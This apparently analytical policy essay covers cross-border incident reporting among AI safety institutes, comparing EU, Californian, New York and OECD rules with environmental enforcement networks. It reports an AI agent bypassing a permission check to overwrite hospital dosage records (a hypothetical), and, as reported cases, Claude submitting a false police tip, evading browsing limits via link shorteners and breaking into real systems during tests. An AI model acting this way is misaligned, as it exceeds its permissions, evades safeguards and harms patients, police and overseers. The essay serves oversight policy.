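The framework makes reports comparable, much as IMPEL's common form did for waste inspections. If France and Japan record severity the same way, an analyst can count serious incidents across both countries. But the framework is voluntary, sets no deadline for reports, and does not specify who should warn whom.

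### One incident under every rule

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 an AI agent maintaining a hospital's software in Lyon works around a permission check and overwrites some dosage records. A nurse relies on one of them, and the patient spends a week in intensive care. The American developer of the underlying model learns of the incident at noon on Wednesday 3 March. The developer also sells the model in California and New York, and a hospital in Nairobi uses the same software.

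| Rule | Must the developer report? | Latest date | Can the recipient warn Kenya? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, as serious harm to health | 18 March | Confidential details only to a regulatory authority with a confidentiality arrangement |
| California | Only if this counts as "loss of control" | 18 March | No rule provides for it |
| New York | Only if this counts as "loss of control" | Noon on 6 March | Perhaps, if "other governmental entities" includes foreign ones |
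| OECD framework | No, but the event counts as an incident | None | The framework has no designated recipient |

New York's definitions don't explain "loss of control". The developer could argue that the incident in Lyon wasn't one, because the agent had malfunctioned and hospital staff could have switched it off at any time. If it takes this view, neither American office will hear about the incident.

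The gap is clearest in California. Its Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal website. Journalists can't fill the gap either, because the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even legislators' copies may have passages removed, CalMatters (2025) reports.

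New York's office has more freedom. It may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the law directs it to consider factors including how severe the incident was and whether the risk continues. A cautious official might still read the phrase as covering only American bodies. The law protects a forwarded report from disclosure under New York's records law, but not from a records request in another country, such as Kenya.

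The EU AI Act's disclosure rules restrict sharing the confidential parts of a report. An official in Brussels could still tell Kenyan authorities that hospitals using a certain program should check their dosage records, as long as the warning reveals nothing confidential. But no rule requires the official to send such a warning, and a busy official may not think to do it.

The American reports also go to offices outside the AI institutes network. For a New York report to reach Kenya's institute, the state office would have to send it to US CAISI, which would then have to forward it, and either may decline. In the waste case, the law required Antwerp to send its message and Bremen to respond.

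Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other American states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would be a useful start, because a report to New York doesn't automatically reach California. It would not help Kenya, but if US CAISI had access to the same platform, foreign institutes would have one American contact instead of several.

Now suppose the nurse notices the absurd dose and nobody is hurt. California and New York would no longer require a report, and the EU probably wouldn't either. The OECD would call it at least a hazard. But the Nairobi hospital still needs the same warning, because its own nurse might not notice.

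### The false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026 Anthropic reported an incident that caused no physical harm and that no reporting law covered. On 18 July the company had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

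The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives.

Two days after the call, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts this and similar cases into four kinds. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Most of these were cases of "persistence", the company's word for working around a restriction instead of stopping.

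Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified every government agency involved, briefed the White House, and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

How much a network could have shortened the 81 days depends on when Anthropic found the tip. If it found the tip in late September, nearly all of the delay was in detection, and no foreign institute could have helped because only Anthropic had the record of what Claude had done. The police had the tip, but they couldn't have told from a useless message on a public form whether a prankster or an AI model wrote it. If Anthropic found the tip in August, a reporting deadline would have helped, but that is a matter for American law, and Anthropic didn't need a foreign institute's help to call the Philadelphia police.

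A network might have given Anthropic a reason to search its records sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident prompted the company to investigate in July. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

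That search covered hacking tests, but the false tip came from a browsing exercise. AISI discovered its own incident ten days after the tip. If it had sent every institute and developer a notice the next day, asking them to search all recent tests with internet access for messages to real people, Anthropic might have found the tip in August. Philadelphia would then have heard about it about two months earlier. This is speculative, because Anthropic might have searched only the tests most like AISI's.

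Even a prompt and specific warning can fail. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company came across them in August while preparing records for METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which was by then about seven months old. All four break-ins happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, so anyone else who used that partner's exercises also needed a warning.

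A network would also have helped police forces abroad. Claude was working on randomly selected pages, and many countries have websites for anonymous tips, so other forces could have received false tips too. A short notice in October could have told them what to look for and whom to contact at Anthropic. The notice would not have prevented the original false tip, but better instructions to the model or testing on a simulated internet might have.

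### A one-page notice

The institutes could start with a notice short enough to write in half an hour, with only what a recipient needs in order to act. Suppose that in the Lyon case the developer reports to the EU AI Office on 4 March, well before its deadline. The Office could send this to its partners the same day:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Reference and contact | EU-2027-014, with the name and telephone number of the duty officer |
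| Dates | Event 1 March; developer knew 3 March; EU AI Office knew 4 March |
| What happened | An AI agent changed dosage records at a hospital. One patient is seriously ill. |
| System affected | Name and version of the hospital software |
| How certain | Changes to records confirmed; cause suspected |
| Risk elsewhere | Possible wherever hospitals use this software |
| What to do now | Stop the agent from changing records. Compare dosages with a backup from before 1 March. |
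| Left out | Name of the model; how the agent got around the check |
| Markings | Amber, strict version; for protective use only; the "what to do now" line may go to any hospital |
| Next update | 7 March |

The same incident may also reach offices in California and New York, and without the reference number an analyst in Seoul could count one injured patient three times. The fields for dates, harm and system should use the OECD's wording so that somebody can later copy the notice into a public database.

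The colour is a Traffic Light Protocol label, and "for protective use only" adds a limit on use like the one in the AI companies' own agreement. The EU AI Office can't promise to forget what it reads in a notice from another institute, but it could agree not to use the notice itself as evidence, and to use its own powers to request information from the company if it wants to investigate.

The line that anyone may pass on is the most important part, because it lets the official in Nairobi telephone the hospital even if offices in Brussels are closed for the night. The sender should leave company secrets out of this line. An institute can then release it without a gateway or the developer's permission, unless its agreement with the company forbids even that.

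For the other fields, the simplest solution is to ask for permission early. The incident report form could include a box that lets the recipient send a short notice to named partner institutes. Most companies would probably tick it for a case like Lyon, because the same failure in Nairobi would cost them more. In California, where the law names no foreign recipient, the developer could send the notice to the institutes itself.

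Deadlines should depend on the danger, and each would run from the moment the institute learns of the incident:

| Level | Example | Send within | Acknowledge within | Update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent: people elsewhere may be in danger now | Lyon | 24 hours | 12 hours | Every three days |
| Serious: a major incident that is under control | AISI's agents, once AISI had stopped them | 72 hours | Two working days | After two weeks |
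| Lesson: little or no harm, but others could repeat the mistake | The Philadelphia tip | Monthly, in a joint list | Not needed | None |

If two institutes disagree about the level, they should use the higher one, just as the waste authorities chose the stricter classification when they could not agree on what was waste. For incidents at the top two levels, the sender should add a final report on causes and repairs within 60 days of the end of the incident. The EU's code gives companies the same period for their final report, so an institute could often base its report on the company's.

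If Kenya's institute has not acknowledged a notice after 12 hours, the sender knows to telephone. Keeping officers on duty at night and at weekends would be a burden for an institute of 20 people, so small institutes could arrange for their country's cybersecurity centre, which may already have staff on call, to receive urgent notices for them.

### Will companies report?

Companies have reason to keep an incident to themselves, because a report may bring fines, lawsuits and bad press, and often nobody else has the records. The penalties for failing to report are modest in New York, where the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

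Developers' disclosures in 2026 are somewhat encouraging. Anthropic published reports on its models' misbehaviour in July, September and October, and OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, as Fortune notes. Most of these events fell outside the legal definitions. But these disclosures come from two companies that chose to make them. Nobody knows how many incidents other developers found and didn't disclose, or missed because they never looked.

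The institutes therefore shouldn't rely on companies alone. Members of the public can also report incidents to the offices in California and New York, and California protects employees of AI companies who report certain dangers. Hospitals, banks and sites like GitHub may notice an attack before the developer does. If a hospital reports an incident to its institute that the developer hasn't, the institute has good reason to ask the developer why.

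Cross-border notices could make the problem worse if every report led to investigations in ten countries. That risk is a good reason to leave out the company's name when recipients can protect themselves without it, as in the Lyon notice, but not a good reason to withhold the warning.

### Will anyone have time to read the notices?

AI companies produce far more records than governments could read. When Anthropic widened its search, it scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The search found the four known break-ins again and none as serious. If the company had sent governments everything the first pass flagged, they would have had to find the four incidents among millions of harmless records.

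Companies therefore have to sort reports before sending them. After that, the number of notices looks manageable. If each of the ten institutes sent one urgent notice a year and one serious notice a month, each would receive 117 notices a year from the other nine, or about two a week. The monthly list would add perhaps an hour of reading.

These numbers are guesses, and more capable agents could increase them. But under the current American definitions, too few reports are more likely than too many, because very few events involve an injury or a risk of catastrophe, and many useful warnings concern near misses. If the institutes did receive too many notices, they could raise the threshold for the "serious" level and leave the urgent one unchanged.

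### Are public databases enough?

The OECD also runs a public database of AI incidents, which even governments that belong to no network can read. It is better than a set of confidential notices for counting incidents or spotting trends over several years.

It is less useful for giving warnings. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The entry, dated 1 September and with a summary written by an AI system, places the incidents between April and July. Eight days after that date, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, so anyone who relied on the entry would have had the wrong starting date.

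A database that depends on published accounts also can't include what companies hold back. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. An institute could have told a trusted partner which kind of website was vulnerable, but attackers would also have been able to read that in a public entry.

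The two can work together if notices become public once the danger has passed. The sender could set a review date in each final account, perhaps six months ahead. Unless somebody gives a specific reason to wait, it could then publish a version without the sensitive parts. New York's office will have to publish something similar, an annual report with anonymised figures, but the first is not due until 2028.

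## Judging whether the network works, and when to make it formal

If the institutes adopted the one-page notice, each might receive 117 notices in the first year. An official who had to justify the cost could easily report that number, but a minister would want to know whether anybody had acted on the notices, and whether any patients or bank customers were safer as a result.

Counting notices, meetings and guides measures *activity*. *Use* means that someone made a different decision because of information from a colleague abroad. An *outcome* is a change in the harm itself, such as a prevented injury.

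Networks mostly count activity because it is the easiest of the three to count. IMPEL's annual report for 2023, its first, lists 71 events, 1,561 travel bookings, 1,250 users of its internal communication platform and about 520 tonnes of carbon emissions. None of these figures shows whether inspectors did their work differently. IMPEL's members know this is a weakness. In September 2023 they met their partner networks of judges, prosecutors and investigators in Rome, and the four networks named measuring the results of enforcement as one of five critical topics in fighting environmental crime.

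### A measure of each for the AI institutes

The AI institutes network is young enough to start recording use and outcomes before habits form. It could begin with one measure of each kind:

| Kind | What to record | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | Notices sent, joint tests finished, and how many members led part of a test | A busy network may change nothing |
| Use | The share of notices after which a recipient did something it would not otherwise have done | Recipients may be polite about each other's notices |
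| Outcome | The time between the first institute learning of a danger and exposed organisations abroad protecting themselves | Shorter exposure doesn't always mean less harm |

To measure whether regulators use the notices, the coordinator could write to every recipient 30 days after an urgent or serious one and ask what it did in response, and whether it would have done the same without the notice. The recipient should attach some proof, such as the message it sent to hospitals. For each notice, the coordinator should leave out of the calculation any recipient that had no reason to act, such as Singapore's institute if nobody in Singapore uses the affected software.

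The outcome measure is the amount of exposure a notice prevents. Suppose 30 Kenyan hospitals use the software from the Lyon case. After a notice from Brussels, they take two days to stop the AI agent from changing records. Without the notice, they would have read about the problem in the news after twelve days. The notice therefore prevents ten days of exposure at each hospital, or 300 hospital-days in total.

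If the agent seriously harms a patient once in every 1,000 hospital-days, those 300 days would have led to 0.3 injuries on average. Most notices of this kind would therefore prevent no injuries, even if the system worked perfectly. The institutes would need many notices over several years to learn much from injury counts, so exposure is the better measure in the meantime.

The twelve-day figure is also a guess about something that didn't happen. The institutes could check it against hospitals that use the same software in countries outside the network, but the comparison would be rough because countries that join may also have hospitals that respond faster.

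### What researchers found about the environmental networks

Nobody appears to have made this kind of comparison for the environmental networks. Researchers have mostly asked the members what they think.

For the master's thesis *Structure and leadership behaviours*, Van Vugt (2021) interviewed 14 IMPEL participants from 11 countries for about 40 minutes each. All of them valued the network highly, mainly because they learned from colleagues who dealt with the same European laws. Some gave examples of using what they had learned. One country's inspectors wanted to fly drones, and foreign colleagues warned them that the images raised privacy problems. When the country's parliament later considered a law on the subject, its members asked about the same problems, and the inspectorate was prepared.

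Other examples suggest that much of IMPEL's work goes unused. One participant described taking new guidelines home to a manager, who said thank you and often threw them away because they didn't match the manager's priorities. Several participants thought the peer reviews worked better because a review team meets the managers in person. This is a reason for the AI institutes to send guidance to whoever decides which tests to run, as well as to the technical staff who attend meetings.

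The interviews have an obvious bias. A national coordinator of IMPEL drew up the list of 23 possible interviewees, although the coordinator tried to include people with different opinions. Most interviewees held central roles, so van Vugt heard little from occasional participants and nothing from authorities that had left. Their criticisms are more convincing than their praise, because they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a network they helped to run. All 14 interviewees spoke of a leadership crisis. The network's top posts were unpaid and close to full-time, and few authorities would lend a skilled official for that long.

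The study of the European Network of Prosecutors for the Environment has a similar limit. In *Fit for purpose?*, Martinius and Mastenbroek (2019) developed a framework for judging whether a network helps officials find new solutions together, and applied it using interviews and the network's own publications. They concluded that the network was a resource for such innovation, but they examined its potential and did not study its specific results.

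The prosecutors share a database of court judgments but leave out the names of defendants. Several of those interviewed said they couldn't exchange information about live cases or individuals because their own rules made it confidential. So even prosecutors, who handle secrets every day, shared only general knowledge through their network.

The largest collection of research is *Environmental Enforcement Networks* (2015), edited by Faure, De Smedt and Stas. It covers networks on several continents in 26 chapters and examines when networking makes enforcement more effective. One chapter offers a matrix for evaluating a network, and another analyses why the East African network succeeded in some respects and failed in others.

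Many contributors to the book wrote about networks they belonged to. In the opening chapter, *Environmental enforcement networks*, Pink (2015) identifies Ken Markowitz with INECE and Michael Faure with the Flemish High Council of Environmental Enforcement. Markowitz co-wrote the chapter on INECE with four others, and Faure and Stas wrote the one on the Flemish council. People who had reported on INECE's seaport inspections also wrote about them in the book. Insiders know details that an outsider would miss, but they are poorly placed to conclude that their network made no difference.

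There is therefore evidence that members use the networks, though it comes largely from their own accounts, and almost no evidence that the networks improve outcomes. Violation rates from joint inspections are a poor measure of outcomes because they depend so much on which shipments inspectors chose to open. The networks may still have helped protect the environment. Pollution depends on laws, prices and the weather as well as on inspectors, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of a network that spends less than two million euros a year.

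### Verdier's argument against informal networks

A better measure would not help if informal networks are bound to fail at the most important tasks. The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued something close to this in 2009, in reply to Slaughter's idea of a world order built largely from such networks.

Verdier's *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* starts from the fact that regulators answer to courts, ministers and legislators at home. These hold them to the national interest, so they can't just pursue what is best for the world. When a common standard would help some countries and hurt others, regulators disagree just as diplomats would. But diplomats can trade a concession on fishing for one on steel, while a bank regulator has only banking rules to offer. The network then either weakens the standard or adopts the one its most powerful members want.

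If members do agree on a standard, each will face pressure at home to apply it loosely. The network can't monitor them properly or punish them, so Verdier expects the agreement to break down over time.

Suppose that delaying an AI model's release by a month would cost its American developer $200 million and save banks and hospitals in other countries $500 million. The net gain would be $300 million, so the other governments could offer the United States something in return for the delay, perhaps on trade. But the testers at US CAISI and AISI have no authority over trade, so they would probably publish a carefully worded statement on responsible release and leave the date unchanged.

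Verdier tested the argument on networks of banking, securities and competition regulators. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for how much capital banks must hold, raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. Banks then gradually persuaded their national regulators to apply the rules more loosely, and the committee could do little about it. Its revised standard relied more on banks' own methods of managing risk, which proved flawed in the 2008 financial crisis.

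The securities regulators cooperated well against fraud when they all came from developed markets. They had much more trouble with offshore financial centres, which attract business partly because their rules are lax. Powerful countries eventually put pressure on those centres through other bodies, including the OECD. Competition authorities reduced delays and inconsistencies when several of them reviewed the same merger, where their interests largely coincided.

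Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) answers critics of networks with two arguments. First, they should compare networks with treaties as they work in practice. States also ignore treaties, and the United Nations and the International Court of Justice have signed up many countries but are often inactive. Second, coordination is valuable even when each party takes part for its own benefit, as when two firms sign a contract because both expect to gain from it.

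The reply also concedes that during the financial crisis the Basel Committee was nearly silent, and the securities regulators offered bland speeches and promised further study. The governments of the G20, a group of major economies, took charge of the international response. Afterwards they kept a closer watch on the financial networks and tried to get them to work together.

Verdier's argument fits the AI institutes better than it fits IMPEL. European inspectors could rely on EU law to deal with governments that fell behind, so IMPEL's record can't show that a network works without enforcement. For the AI institutes, agreeing on common test methods is mostly a matter of coordination, since every member gains from comparable scores. But their interests conflict over who sees a model first, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it asked companies to keep new models from British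 testers. Countries also compete over early warning when one of them can use a head start, even though it looks like something everyone would want to share.

If the network failed on a question, that would show that the question needs people with more authority than testers have. It wouldn't prove that a treaty would do better, so the defender's comparison with treaties still matters.

### Why IMPEL became a legal association

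A network can become formal in two ways. It can become a legal entity with its own statutes and bank account, as IMPEL did in 2008. Or lawmakers can give its members duties towards each other, as EU lawmakers did in the waste rules.

IMPEL worked informally for sixteen years before it registered as an international non-profit association in Belgium. IEEP traces the change to the European Commission's 2005 review of the network, which led IMPEL to reconsider its working methods and legal basis.

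The main practical gain was that IMPEL could sign agreements and manage grants in its own name. It now has a partnership agreement with the Commission that runs from 2022 to 2027. IMPEL reports that in 2023 it had about €452,000 to run the network and €1.19 million for projects. The EU's LIFE programme, which funds environmental work, provided 70 per cent of the running costs and 95 per cent of the project money, or about 88 per cent of the total. Members' 30 per cent contribution covers only running costs, and some of it is staff time rather than fees.

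Participants disagreed about how this money affects the network. Some told van Vugt that the Commission left them free to choose their work. Others welcomed its influence, because a project the Commission wants is more likely to be useful. A third view was that IMPEL would lose its members if it stopped working on what they needed. One participant worried that inspectors might not speak openly about failures at home if the Commission could hold those failures against their governments.

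The new legal form also brought more administration. IMPEL needed people who understood budgets, contracts and staff management, but its leaders were environmental officials who had volunteered. It is hard to say how much of the strain came from the legal form, because the network was also growing and its members increasingly differed in what they could contribute. One participant said that many countries "mainly consume", usually because they lack the means to do more.

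The shortage of leaders seems to have eased since the interviews. In November 2023 IMPEL's members elected a chair from Italy and a vice-chair from Kosovo, and other volunteers had also stood. The board had visited the authorities in Kosovo earlier that year to encourage them to take part. Van Vugt's interviewees recommended such visits, among other remedies, and the AI institutes' coordinator could try them with members that have gone quiet.

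Becoming an association gave IMPEL no power over its members. Their duty to help each other with waste shipments came from EU law, and the 2024 regulation made official much of what inspectors had been doing voluntarily, including holding regular meetings and sharing risk assessments. Getting regulators to share information they would rather withhold requires a legal duty of this kind, which a network cannot create by changing its own statutes.

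### INECE's host, and who should host the AI network

The Environmental Law Institute in Washington serves as INECE's secretariat, so INECE doesn't need a large staff or office of its own. This is cheap and sensible for a network that mainly trains people and circulates public documents. But the network would suffer if the host lost interest or ran short of money, and INECE has also depended heavily on a few funders.

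The AI institutes network is in a similar position, with the United Kingdom's government as its coordinator. The British government has money for this work now, but it also has national interests, and a future government may have other priorities. British disclosure law would also apply to any shared files the coordinator held. A private research institute like INECE's host would be a poor place to store jailbreaks.

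The members could reduce the risk cheaply. Running IMPEL costs about €450,000 a year, excluding its projects. If the AI institutes needed a similar sum, each of the ten could pay €45,000 a year, and no single government could close the secretariat by withdrawing. They would need a legal association, or at least a trustworthy host with a separate account, to hold the money. For now, the members could keep the host and agree to rotate the coordinator's post every two years, with a deputy from the country next in line.

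### Four alternatives to the network

A treaty body offers the most if states can agree to create one. Its inspectors would have a right to enter laboratories, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, and its budget wouldn't depend on one country's election. Governments could also trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another, which the regulators Verdier describes can't do. China could join on the same terms as everyone else.

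The main difficulties with a treaty are membership and time. The United States signed the Basel Convention on hazardous waste in 1990 but has never ratified it. An AI treaty without the United States, where most of the leading developers are, would leave out the models that matter most. A treaty that tied its duties to a particular test might also be out of date before it took effect.

A circle of allies could start much sooner. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, and four of the five belong to the AI institutes network. They have secure systems and cleared staff, so they could exchange a classified result that no civilian institute could send to Nairobi. This is the best arrangement for the few findings that would be disastrous in the wrong hands. But it does nothing for Kenya, Japan or the EU, and the American request of September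 2026 shows that even Britain can't count on being told first.

A company-run exchange includes the people who can fix the models. An engineer at one developer can send a jailbreak to an engineer at another, who may block it the same day without consulting a government lawyer. The Frontier Model Forum already runs an exchange like this among its members. But companies decide what to share, and they would abandon an exchange that embarrassed them too often. Governments also need some warnings to get problems outside the model fixed, such as a vulnerability in a hospital's software.

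National law with disclosure gateways is the only one of the four that can both require a company to hand over information and allow an official to send it abroad, and it needs no foreign government's agreement. A legislature can also write the secrecy rules to suit the information. The drawback is that a country's law has limited power over foreign companies. Kenya could pass an excellent statute and still learn little from a California developer with no office in Nairobi. For most frontier models, American law matters more than any other. EU law comes second because few developers can afford to give up the European market.

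These options can work alongside the network. The EU already combines binding waste law with informal contacts between inspectors, and an AI law with a gateway would still need testers who know whom to call. The network is most useful for sharing methods, passing on everyday warnings and training smaller institutes, and least useful when a company refuses to cooperate or two governments want different things.

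### The Accord, the bills and the Compact

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence belongs with the company-run arrangements, although a president signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and leaders of six companies agreed on 29 September 2026 to four layers of control for frontier models. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

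The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, though according to the text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set January dates for standards on controls and for board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

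If the auditors are competent, they will soon know more about these companies than most AI institutes do. But their findings go to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers provides for telling a foreign government. The institutes should therefore ask now for a clause in the auditors' contracts that lets an auditor tell named institutes about a serious and immediate danger. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could invite someone from the network to explain the July guidance on testing.

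*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that by early December members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for national laws, none of which had been enacted. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

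A law like this would solve the network's largest problem, because American testers would no longer depend on consent. It might also let the EU share information with Washington through the AI Act's gateway, since a new American regulator would clearly count as a "regulatory authority". For the US to share information in return, the bill would need its own gateway, which could be a short section naming the kinds of foreign body that may receive information and what they must promise first.

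Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is somewhere between the network and a treaty. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

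Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the companies and that the four principles were the start of a conversation (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The principles don't cover who should receive an incident report or how soon. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

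The G20 is a promising place for this because it includes China and its leaders can make trades that testers can't. Of the network's ten members, only Kenya and Singapore have no seat of their own, although the African Union has one. The financial crisis is a fair precedent, since the G20's political leaders stepped in when the specialists' networks could not respond. But G20 agreements aren't legally binding, and a text that both Washington and Beijing accept may include very little about access or deadlines. If Britain wants something the network can use, it should ask for one specific promise, that no government will delay an urgent safety warning to the others for commercial reasons.

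### When to make the rules formal

Formal rules can come too early. In Europe, they would have if they had been adopted while governments still disagreed about what an "inspection plan" was. The AI institutes should expect similar disputes over terms such as "loss of control".

Waiting also has a cost, and "when the time is right" is too easy to postpone. The members could agree on conditions in advance, each tied to the kind of rule that would solve the problem:

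| Condition | Formal rule it should trigger |
| --- | --- |
| A leading developer refuses an institute a test of a dangerous ability, or forbids it to warn partners of a serious danger | National law that gives the institute power to demand information, with a gateway for partners |
| In one year, members send two or more urgent notices late, or one late notice precedes a serious injury abroad | A legal duty on institutes to warn each other within a fixed time |
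| A government stops companies or its own institute from sharing with other members | A written agreement between governments that protects urgent warnings |
| Members agree that a model is dangerous but can't agree on who should bear the cost of a delay | Negotiation between political leaders, and a treaty if the problem keeps returning |
| Members have used the same definitions and notice form for two years with few disputes | Adoption of the definitions in national reporting laws |
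| The secretariat needs money from several governments | A legal association, as IMPEL became |

The exact numbers matter less than choosing them before an incident, when nobody yet knows whose company will be involved. The coordinator should report each year which conditions the network has met. Someone outside the institutes should check that report, because a member that sent a notice late will be tempted to call it on time.

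The condition about government interference was met in September 2026. The interruption was short and the White House reversed it, so a treaty would be excessive, but no publicly known measure would prevent a repeat at the next launch. A short agreement between the US and UK governments could require American authorities, when they want to test a model first, to send AISI a one-sentence warning about any dangerous ability on the day they find it. Other members could sign the same text later.

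The condition on refusals is harder to judge, because Anthropic's reported refusal of a British test came in the same month as the White House's request. A refusal made at the request of a company's own government needs a different remedy from one made because the company dislikes the test. Britain could let AISI demand access from any developer that sells in Britain, but a developer facing a British order and a conflicting American request might delay its British launch. The agreement between governments should therefore come first.

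A treaty body would make sense if such agreements failed repeatedly, or if a serious incident persuaded the United States and China that they both needed inspections. Negotiators would then need test methods that worked, definitions that people had already argued over, and officials who knew each other. The network can develop all three now without anyone's permission.
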